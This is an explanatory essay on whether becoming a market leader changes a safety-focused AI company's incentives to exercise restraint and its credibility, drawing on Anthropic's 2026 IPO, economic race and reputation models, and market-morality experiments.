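# How Market Leadership Changes a Safety-Focused Firm's Incentives and Reputation

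## The question, the companies and the rival predictions

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company known for its Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) cites several former employees who said the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted to control such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

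Five years later Anthropic is among the most valuable companies in the world. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, plus $26.0 billion from a private sale of stock to seven technology companies, including its competitors Google and Microsoft. SpaceX had set the previous record in June, when it raised $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion by the figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company's filing before the sale included 93 pages of risk factors. Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive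 growth period for the AI startup* that these included the possibility that advanced AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

A company that set out to make a dangerous technology safer has thus become one of its largest sellers.

### Credibility and incentives

That success raises two questions, which commentators often treat as one. The first, about credibility, is whether governments, rivals and the public should still believe such a firm when it asks for restraint. The second, about incentives, is whether the firm still has reason to practise the restraint it recommends.

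Restraint here means delaying, limiting or forgoing the training or release of a model because of its risks. A company may exercise it whatever its competitors do (unilateral restraint), or only if they verifiably do the same (conditional restraint). The two are easily confused. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised unilateral restraint. He said Anthropic would build and release its models no faster than it could satisfy itself of their safety, however long that took, and that neither commercial nor political pressure would hurry it, as NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as making a narrower commitment, in which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but considers the rest of its plan for pacing the frontier worthwhile only if the whole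 industry joins in.

Credibility can mean how far an audience should change its beliefs because of what a speaker says, or how far it actually does. The two differ when listeners keep trusting a speaker who no longer deserves it, or dismiss a true warning because the speaker profits from it. Since anyone can profess concern, a listener who wants to know a speaker's real aims does better to look for costly signals, meaning acts that someone with other aims would not take. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) gives an example. When OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, it offered Dario Amodei the post or a merger of the two companies, and Amodei declined both. Dubach considers this the costliest signal of sincerity available to Amodei. It is probably weaker than that, because someone who merely expected his own company to be worth more would also have declined, and each founder's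 stake in Anthropic is now worth more than $20 billion.

A comfortable lead may also make it easier for a firm to be cautious, yet fewer people may trust its motives, because any limit it asks for would now protect its own position.

### What it means to lead

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Market leadership among these companies can mean being first or nearly first in model capability, revenue or access to capital. As of late 2026, no company clearly leads on all three measures.

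Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough in capability that a single release can change their ranking. Mowshowitz describes a difficult third quarter for Anthropic, when users disliked several of its Opus models and OpenAI's Astra made a strong impression.

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI in reported revenue, with $17 billion in the three months to the end of September against about $10 billion. The comparison is rough because the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Google's AI income is hard to compare with theirs because it sells its models alongside advertising and cloud services. Anthropic's lead also widened more slowly in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by about 47%, slightly less than OpenAI's, after growing by about 144% in the second. Its amended prospectus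 shows an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to the high price of compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) bought at short notice, and to $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Excluding the charitable charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic still made a profit, whereas OpenAI "remains far off from profitability", according to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

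Access to capital favours Google, which can pay for its models out of the profits of older businesses. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its listing brought in more. OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until 2027. But Anthropic also has about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, most of them for compute and infrastructure, and investors' enthusiasm can fade fast. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports that the shares fell below the offer price in early trading on 24 November, five days after the debut.

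Leadership in this market is contested, and a company can gain it on one measure while losing it on another. This complicates any claim about how leadership affects a firm, because a secure leader and one with a close rival may have different reasons to be careful.

### Four predictions

Anthropic describes its strategy as a race to the top, in which a commercially successful safe developer leads its rivals to copy its safety practices. As Dubach reconstructs the argument, powerful AI will arrive whether or not cautious companies build it. If they abstain, less cautious companies set the standard for everyone. If they reach the frontier, they can hire the best researchers in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems follow intended goals), speak to governments with some authority, and show competitors that careful development is profitable. On this account, leadership also gives a company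 room to be cautious. Dario Amodei told CNBC, in an interview that Huamani quotes, that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 and use the surplus to build the model the right way.

If Anthropic is right, rivals should adopt safety practices after it does, including where they face no legal pressure. Anthropic should also delay or limit its releases more as its lead grows. Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread through the industry, and judged in May 2026 that capabilities were spreading faster. Similar policies at rival companies are weak evidence either way. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later published similar frameworks, but Dubach points out that similar regulatory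 pressure could explain the resemblance. Amodei's claim about 90 miles an hour is even harder to check. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but outsiders cannot see how fast the company might otherwise have gone.

Many people in the AI safety community, the network of researchers and policy experts from which Anthropic drew most of its early staff, expect the opposite. They fear mission drift, a gradual move away from an organisation's stated social purpose towards its commercial goals, which can happen without anyone deciding on it. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, so the company signs long contracts for it. These are paid for out of sales, which depend on frequent releases. In time managers come to see a proposed delay as a threat to the company, and therefore to its mission.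 Mowshowitz finds a version of this reasoning in the prospectus. As he summarises it, the core of the business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that both it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Adler has a professional interest here, as he co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

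If these critics are right, we would expect Anthropic to loosen its commitments as the commercial stakes rise, to make its promises of unilateral restraint conditional, and to lose people who joined for the sake of safety. Anthropic's decision in early 2026 to drop its pledge to pause fits this pattern, but a company might also drop such a pledge because it had learned from experience that the rule was a bad one. The record would support the critics if the changes followed commercial pressure more closely than new evidence about risk.

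David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, took a more cynical view. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Regulatory capture means shaping rules to serve the firms they regulate, for example by burdening those firms' smaller rivals. Much of the cost of an audit or a licence is the same for every developer, so a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can easily afford a bill that could close a start-up. Huamani reports that other sceptics question why Anthropic dwells on catastrophe while presenting itself as the natural solution. Such warnings can also serve as advertising, because they imply that the company's product is powerful.

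On this view, the rules a leader requests should burden it less than its competitors, and it should resist those that would restrict it most. Sincere and cynical companies would both lobby for regulation, so lobbying alone does not distinguish them. The timing of a proposal is also weak evidence. When Dario Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI was catching up, and a company that is losing its lead has as much to gain from a freeze as one that is safely ahead. The content of a proposal is better evidence, especially whether it would make the leader stop something it was about to do. Self-interested warnings could still be true, but listeners would need other grounds for believing them. Sacks himself was an investor in technology companies and an official who favoured light regulation.

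Scholars of corporate governance put less weight on market position and more on who can overrule whom. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives that benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. Anthropic also has a mission guardian, a person or body with legal power to override investors or managers for the sake of a company's mission. Its guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of the directors, though the founders and voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back an advanced model, founders and employees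 could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. They would have a motive, since employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity.

If law and ownership decide the outcome, companies with similar market positions but different charters should behave differently. A company whose charter and owners stay the same should behave much the same before and after it takes the lead. In a serious dispute, the people with power to overrule management should visibly use it. Success also changes ownership, which complicates this view. The listing gave Anthropic new shareholders and made many of its staff rich, so legal control and market position are not separate causes.

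### The limits of a single case

Anthropic's history is not enough to show which prediction is right, because nobody can observe an Anthropic that stayed small. As the company grew, its models became more capable and its competitors stronger, and either change could explain conduct that critics blame on its success. Its time in the lead has also been short, since it overtook OpenAI by some measures only in 2026, and it has had public shareholders for only weeks. Much of the testimony comes from Anthropic, its competitors or people who have fallen out with one of them. OpenAI is the obvious comparison because its founders also professed a mission to benefit humanity, but the two companies are hardly independent cases, since they share former colleagues, a major investor in Microsoft and the same market.

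Other kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap. Economic models show which assumptions about profits, rivals and danger make a leader more or less careful, but they cannot establish that those assumptions hold. Experimenters can vary competition while holding everything else fixed, though usually with small stakes and for only an hour or two. Studies of hospitals, microlenders and rating agencies follow real organisations under commercial pressure for years, but in industries whose products nobody thought might end civilisation. Charters and court cases establish who may overrule a company's managers, and the record of benefit corporations gives some idea of how often that power is used. The nearest historical parallel to Anthropic's appeals is earlier market leaders that asked for limits on their own industries, and the results of those cases are known. Anthropic's own documents, releases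 and resignations bear most directly on the question, but they are also the evidence that interested parties have influenced most.

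## What economic models predict about a leader's caution and credibility

Economists have modelled most parts of this problem, though often for other industries. They use models of races and innovation to work out when a leading firm has reason to be careful, and models of communication and reputation to work out when others should believe what it says. The results show which facts about a leader matter, including some that are not obvious.

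### How far ahead a careful leader must be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds the AI successfully, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity towards the others. A team with e = 0 does not mind which team succeeds, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

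Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. Conceding is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then receives 1 − e. The follower gains by overtaking when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

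The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/e, capped at 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the last case the follower would have to drop its safety below 0.4 to win, and it does better by conceding, which is worth 0.5. The units are arbitrary, so these percentages are not forecasts, but they show that a narrow lead is worth little. They also support Dario Amodei's claim that a company with speed to spare can slow down. Anthropic's RSP makes the same connection in a clause that applies when the company leads.

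Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but their derivation of Δ/e uses only the follower's enmity and leaves out the leader's own concern for safety. Even a conscientious leader can stay in front only by being no more careful than its closest rival allows. A safety-focused firm in the lead can make room for more caution by lengthening its lead or by making its rivals less averse to its success. In second place, such a firm may do harm. If its founders think the leader cannot be trusted with powerful AI, their enmity is high, and the pressure they exert forces the leader to take more risks.

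More competitors also make the race more dangerous by narrowing the typical lead. If two teams have random capabilities between 0 and 1, the gap between them averages one third, and at enmity 1 the chance of disaster averages two thirds. With five teams, the gap between the top two averages one sixth, and the average risk rises to five sixths.

A more surprising result concerns information. Take two teams at enmity 1, with capabilities spread between 0 and 2. If neither knows any capability, including its own, both choose total safety. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33%, and if both know everything it is 42%. Armstrong and colleagues explain that a team takes risks when it knows that a rival is close. (At low enmity, common knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is safest of all.)

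In the model, teams choose once and the winner takes everything, whereas actual developers release a series of AI models, earn money from each, and can change course when they see what their competitors do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally, because it gives them all a payoff of zero.

### When a leader will wait for its rival

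*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability does at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk does not fall, and may rise, as the firm moves further past the threshold. The firms care only about profit, which increases with a firm's own capability and decreases with its rival's.

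Whether such firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger in a single number, the effective hazard. Its thresholds depend on g, the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed; α, the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit; and β, the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm gains by abandoning alone) and a permanent race is not. Between these thresholds, a safe pace and a permanent race are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

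The worked example has an effective hazard of 0.9, in the range where either outcome is possible. The leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold. If it expects its rival to slow down after drawing level, it does best to keep to the threshold and let the rival catch up. If it expects the rival to race regardless, slowing down would earn it 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 for racing, so it races. Only the leader's expectations about the rival differ between the two cases. This gives the leader a respectable basis for holding back only when it expects its rival to slow down too. It also makes racing easy to excuse, because the decision depends on a belief about the rival and a difference in profit of under 2%.

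Above the upper boundary, even a purely selfish leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that never will. Still, a firm that warns of extreme danger but refuses to slow down alone may believe its own warning. When capabilities are already far beyond the threshold, the leader would lose so much from a long wait that it may race for good. It may also start slowing down too late because it had thought the danger was smaller.

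In this model, restraint is more effective when it comes from the leader, because the risk depends on the most capable firm. If the leader pauses, the danger stops growing and begins to shrink, at least until the follower catches up, whereas a pause by the follower does not change the danger. With three companies as close as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a pause by any one of them would achieve much less. A leader that slows down also gives up its lead, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a careful developer must stay at the frontier to have influence.

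Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can race undetected for that long. With g at one half, six months of concealment give it a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. In the middle range of danger, a long enough delay makes a safe pace impossible to sustain. Openness was harmful in the 2013 model because teams could use it only to decide how much to gamble, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it lets each firm respond when the other cheats. That is closer to the position of companies that release models every few months. Outside evaluators such as METR shorten the delay, but if only Anthropic admits them, its competitors can check on Anthropic while it still cannot check on them.

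Other recent models differ over whether a larger catastrophe makes firms more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), one winner takes the whole prize, and the cost of a catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way. That cost therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying with waiting, so players race however terrible the outcome. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), developers' choices depend heavily on the risk of disaster. When two developers each commit to being always safe or always unsafe, they earn 59 each if both are safe, while an unsafe developer facing a safe one expects 121.6 if it escapes disaster. Both are unsafe when the risk is below about 51%, and both are safe when it is above about 92%. Between those levels, either both staying safe or both staying unsafe can last.

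The disagreement is about whether a firm's own restraint changes the chance of catastrophe. However frightened it is, a firm has no reason to hold back if it thinks someone else will build the same system just as dangerously, but it does have a reason if its pause would delay the danger. The clear leader in a field with few competitors is in the best position to claim that its pause would do so. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

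### What an incumbent has to lose

Economists have long debated how much a dominant firm gains from the next invention. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared a monopolist with an inventor in a competitive industry. If the monopolist already earns P and would earn P′ with the new technology, the invention is worth only P′ − P to it. An outsider with no existing profit gains all of P′ if the invention makes the old technology obsolete. Economists call this the replacement effect because part of the monopolist's new profit replaces the old. It implies that a secure leader has less reason than an outsider to hurry to innovate.

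Arrow's monopolist, however, does not risk losing its market. In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist that does may outspend even a more efficient challenger to get a patent first.

A single example shows both effects. An incumbent earns 100 a year. It would earn 140 if it launched the next product, but only 40 if a rival launched it instead, in which case the rival would earn 60. If no rival can launch, the incumbent gains 40 by launching. If a rival will certainly launch otherwise, the incumbent gains 100, the difference between 140 and 40. The rival has only 60 to gain, so the incumbent will outspend it. The incumbent has more at stake because competition lowers combined profit from 140 to 100. If the incumbent thinks the rival will launch with probability q, its own launch is worth 40 + 60q.

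If an early launch is dangerous and the incumbent puts the expected harm at 50, it waits when unthreatened, because it would gain only 40, but launches when threatened. If it puts the harm at 80, it still launches when threatened, but a rival that took the danger equally seriously would not, because the rival would gain only 60. For any harm between 60 and 100, then, the incumbent launches only because it believes its rival is less worried about the danger. A firm whose founders left a competitor they considered reckless may be especially ready to believe that. If they are wrong, their distrust causes a dangerous launch that would not otherwise have happened.

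Arrow's result may not apply well to AI. He regarded a temporary monopoly that new firms can challenge as closer to competition than to monopoly, and any current leader in AI fits that description. He also studied inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains that his argument does not carry over directly to new products, because a seller can keep the old product on the market and offer each version to different customers. AI companies do this when they sell cheaper models alongside their best one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm facing competition, if the new product is better than the old one.

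Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the case for preemption depends on nobody being able to sell the patent afterwards. If firms can trade patents, the more efficient entrant always wins the race. In AI there is usually no single patent to win, and a competitor can release a similar model soon after the leader does, so launching first protects only the value of a head start, which may be far less than 100.

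How much a leader loses by delaying a release for safety depends on its customers. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, argues that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on how many profitable sales would move to whichever firm offered more. Few sales move when customers have strong brand preferences or find switching expensive. A leader with loyal customers therefore loses little by delaying, while one with the same market share whose customers can switch easily may lose a lot. Revenue figures alone do not show which kind of leader Anthropic is.

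### Scruples under competition

These innovation models do not include firms with ethical concerns. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) studies firms that care about both profit and the harm they do, and finds that under certain conditions, a firm's ethical conduct does not depend on how much competition it faces.

Imagine a safeguard that costs an AI company $1 per customer to run. It also annoys customers, for instance by refusing some of their requests, and they would want another $1 off the price to put up with it. The company values the harm prevented at $3 per customer. It adopts the safeguard, because it gives up $2 for something it values at $3, and the comparison is the same for a thousand customers or a million. Tougher competition does make customers quicker to leave over the safeguard. But it also reduces the profit on each customer, so each departure costs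 less, and the two effects cancel exactly. In the notation of Dewatripont and Tirole, the firm chooses a level of ethics, a, such that

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a).

The left side is the value the firm places on slightly better conduct, per unit sold. The right side is the extra production cost plus the discount customers require. Neither demand nor the number of rivals appears in the equation.

This holds only if a firm can change its prices. If prices are fixed, the firm cannot compensate customers for the safeguard and can compete only by dropping it. The firm also needs enough profit to absorb the lower price. The safeguard in the example reduces a profit of $20 per customer to $18. If competition has already driven the profit down to $1, the safeguard turns it into a $1 loss, which only a company with very patient backers can sustain for long. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when competition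 is intense and customers prefer less ethical suppliers, even the most scrupulous firms and nonprofits behave like the least ethical for-profit company in the market. By this argument, a leader with healthy margins is more likely to keep its standards than a struggling firm.

The result also holds only if both the cost of good conduct and the value the firm places on it grow in proportion to sales. A company might instead object to an act in itself and be willing to give up $3 million to avoid it, however large the company is. If avoiding the act requires a safeguard that costs $2 per customer, the company keeps the safeguard with one million customers, when it costs $2 million, but drops it with ten million, when it costs $20 million. Dewatripont and Tirole likewise show that when firms care about the act and not its total consequences, ethics counts for less relative to profit as output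 grows.

Catastrophic risk may work in a similar way. The danger of a new frontier model depends mainly on what it can do and less on how many people use it, although more users do mean more opportunities for misuse. The revenue a company loses by delaying the model, however, grows with its customer base. A company that weighs the danger against the lost revenue will therefore find delay harder to justify as it gets bigger, even if its values never change. This is perhaps the most direct way success could alter a safety-focused firm's conduct. But a bigger company can also better afford a given loss, and it has more to lose itself if the catastrophe happens.

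### Believing a speaker who stands to gain

Economists call a claim cheap talk when the speaker can make it without penalty and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that listeners can still learn something from cheap talk if the speaker wants roughly what they want. Suppose the danger of AI lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a government wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A company knows the danger but wants rules 0.1 stricter than that. It cannot credibly report a precise figure, because the government expects it to exaggerate. At best it can say "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high", meaning anything above. After "low" the government sets its rules at 0.15, the middle of that range, and after "high" at 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants rules of 0.4, which is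 equally far from both. It therefore prefers 0.15 when the danger is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wants rules at least 0.25 stricter than the danger warrants, the government learns nothing from what it says.

A warning from a company that would profit from strict rules is therefore vague at best. Its reassurances are more informative, because "low" covers a much narrower range of risk than "high". If strict rules would hurt the company, its reassurances are vague at best and its warnings are more informative. So a listener needs to know whether the company would gain or lose from strict rules. This is not obvious for an AI leader, because rules might reduce its sales as well as protect it.

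Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a rule that also raises its own costs. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay $20 million a year for audits. A leader with ten million subscribers pays $2 per subscriber, and a rival with one million pays $20. If some small rivals leave the market and the others raise their prices, the leader may be able to charge each subscriber $5 more a year. If it keeps its subscribers, it gains $30 million a year after paying for the audits. A rule that applies only to the most capable models could instead burden the leader first.

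People often support the same law for different reasons, some moral and some commercial. In 1983, the American economist Bruce Yandle described this as an alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the laws because they removed legal competition for the day. The two groups in Yandle's example are separate, but a safety-focused company that leads its market can have both motives, sincerely believing in a law that it also profits from.

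Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much credibility this can cost. Start with an even chance that a company is sincere. Sincere companies call for restraint with probability 0.9. If restraint would bring a self-interested company little benefit, it might do so with probability 0.3. When a listener hears the call, the probability that the company is sincere becomes

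(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Now suppose the company becomes a market leader and restraint would protect its lead, so that even a self-interested firm in its position would call for restraint with probability 0.8. The same statement now raises the probability that the company is sincere only to 0.53. The company may be just as sincere as before, but its statement has lost nearly all its value as evidence of sincerity. Whether the company is sincere is also a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. If a self-interested company would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, its warning is not evidence of danger either way.

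*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula that helps test whether a pause always benefits the leader and hurts the laggard. The formula is for two countries but applies equally well to two companies. If both pause, the frontrunner eventually wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead, σ measures how uncertain the technology is, and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.72. When the lead equals the uncertainty, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning and the laggard has a 27% chance.

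The appeal of a freeze depends on what each firm expects to happen without one. If the frontrunner expects its lead to double, the same formula puts its chance at 88%, so a freeze would lower its chance by 15 percentage points and raise the laggard's by the same amount. If it instead expects the laggard to draw level, its chance would fall to 50%, and a freeze would keep it 23 points higher. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking therefore matters more than who is ahead. A leader whose lead is shrinking has the strongest competitive reason to ask for a freeze, but a laggard that is falling further behind has one too.

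These gains and losses always add up to zero, so competition alone cannot explain why a leader and a laggard with the same expectations would both want a freeze. A shared fear of disaster could explain it, and so could a shared wish to spend less on compute and charge higher prices, much as a cartel would.

A costly signal can restore credibility, but a leader has to sacrifice more than a laggard to send one. Suppose a rule would be worth 50 to a self-interested leader and 5 to a self-interested laggard. The laggard can show sincerity by giving up 10 for the rule, since a self-interested company would not give up 10 to gain 5. The leader has to give up more than 50. It might hold back a finished model that its competitors could not yet match, or support a version of the rule that restricts it more than anyone else. In practice, outsiders seldom know how much a rule is worth to the company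 proposing it, so they cannot tell whether a sacrifice is large enough.

### Reputation at stake

Research on reputation gives a reason to trust large firms more, whereas the models so far have mostly shown growth making a firm's promises less credible. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that customers pay a trusted seller a premium, and that the seller will keep a promise no court enforces if the future premiums it would lose are worth more than it could gain by cheating. Carl Shapiro added in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that a new firm must first build its reputation by selling good products for less than they cost to make, an investment that the later premium repays.

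Suppose a reputation for safety brings a company an extra 10 a year indefinitely. At an interest rate of 10%, that reputation is worth 100 today. Breaking a safety promise would save the company 20, but the reputation would become worthless if outsiders detected the breach. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected loss is 50 and the company keeps its promise. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 10 and a purely self-interested company breaks its promise. The expected loss equals the saving when the chance of detection is 20%.

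If the company becomes ten times bigger, its reputation is worth 1,000. If breaking the promise still saves 20, a detection probability of just over 2% is enough to keep the company honest. But if the promise was to delay a release, the saving from breaking it grows with sales too. If that saving rises to 200, the detection probability must again be at least 20%. A larger reputation therefore restrains a firm more only if its value grows faster than the gain from breaking the promise.

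Detection also deters a breach only if someone acts on it. If customers have no good alternative, many of them will stay after a scandal. When the company loses only half the value of its reputation after a breach, the required probability of detection in the example rises from 20% to 40%. A firm that leads in capability is the hardest to replace, so it may get away with more. Customers may not even object. Someone who uses a chatbot to write software has little personal reason to leave if the company shortens its tests for catastrophic risks, and may be glad to get the new model sooner. Employees, regulators and investors could punish the company instead, if they learned of the breach and were willing to act.

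*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which teams divide the market in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions risks exposure, after which nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. If skipping precautions doubles a team's speed, its market share against a careful rival rises from one half to two thirds, so it gains as long as the probability of exposure is below 25%. This figure ignores the cost of precautions and any prize for finishing first, both of which make skipping precautions more attractive and raise the probability of exposure needed to deter it.

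Outsiders may also struggle to tell which company is careful. In *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, Baland and Ferroni (2026) revise Dewatripont and Tirole's model by assuming that customers see only the average conduct of an industry. A firm then bears the full cost of its good behaviour but receives only 1/n of the benefit in an industry of n firms. In their example, where the firm's conscience and its customers' each have a weight of 1, a single firm chooses an ethical level of 1.41. Two firms choose 1.00 each, and the level falls towards 0.62 as more enter. The decline comes entirely from the weaker reward from customers, since each firm's conscience is as strong as before. A prominent leader may escape part of this problem because journalists and evaluators are more likely to examine it separately. If Baland and Ferroni are right, careful developers have a commercial interest in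 outside audits that let customers distinguish them from less careful ones.

Reputation supports a leader's promises about its own conduct much better than its warnings or its advice to others. If Anthropic promises to test its models before releasing them, outsiders have some chance of finding out if it doesn't, and its size may make the promise more credible. If it warns that AI is dangerous or that everyone should slow down, it breaks no promise by being wrong, so the earlier doubts about cheap talk fully apply. A large company may therefore deserve more trust than a small one about its own conduct, but less about what others should do.

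Reputation gives a company less reason to keep even checkable promises if it expects the race to end soon. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller behaves well because it hopes to keep selling. Suppose the company in the example thinks its reputation will matter for only two more years, because by then someone will have built a decisive system. The remaining premiums are worth about 17, less than the 20 it could save by breaking its promise, so a purely self-interested company would break it even if detection were certain. AI companies that predict transformative systems within a few years are therefore predicting the conditions in which reputation restrains them least. A breach that caused a global catastrophe might also leave no customers to punish the company.

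## Experiments on competition, moral conduct and self-interested speakers

Economic models have to assume how much a firm cares about the harm it does. Experimenters can measure something close to this in people, by randomly assigning who faces competition and then observing who takes money at a third party's expense. Other experimenters have tested whether audiences put more trust in speakers who argue against their own interest. Most participants were students or online workers.

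### A mouse or ten euros

Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, asked people in Bonn to choose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would die unless a participant saved them, and participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 45.9% took €10 and let the mouse die. Others bargained in pairs, as "buyer" and "seller", over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of these sellers, 72.2% were willing to accept €10 or less. When nine sellers faced seven buyers, the share of willing traders was 76% and the average price of a mouse's life fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). The setting made little difference when people traded goods of no moral significance. Falk and Szech concluded that markets lower moral standards.

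Breyer and Weimann disputed this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (2014), pointing out that about as many mice died in the paired bargaining (47.7%) as when people decided alone (45.9%). Falk and Szech argued that fewer should have died, because a deal needs two willing people. If 45.9% of people are willing, both people in a random pair will be willing only 21% of the time (0.459 × 0.459). Breyer and Weimann answered that this benchmark is too low, since someone who would accept €5 can strike a deal with someone who insists on €15. They are right, but the correct benchmark depends on the lowest price each person would have taken, so similar death rates do not prove that bargaining left morals unchanged.

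Their other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that any of several differences between the pairs and the people who decided alone could explain the result. People who decided alone faced a fixed price and made one decision, which they knew counted, while the pairs negotiated the price, shared the responsibility and played ten rounds, of which only one, drawn at random, took effect.

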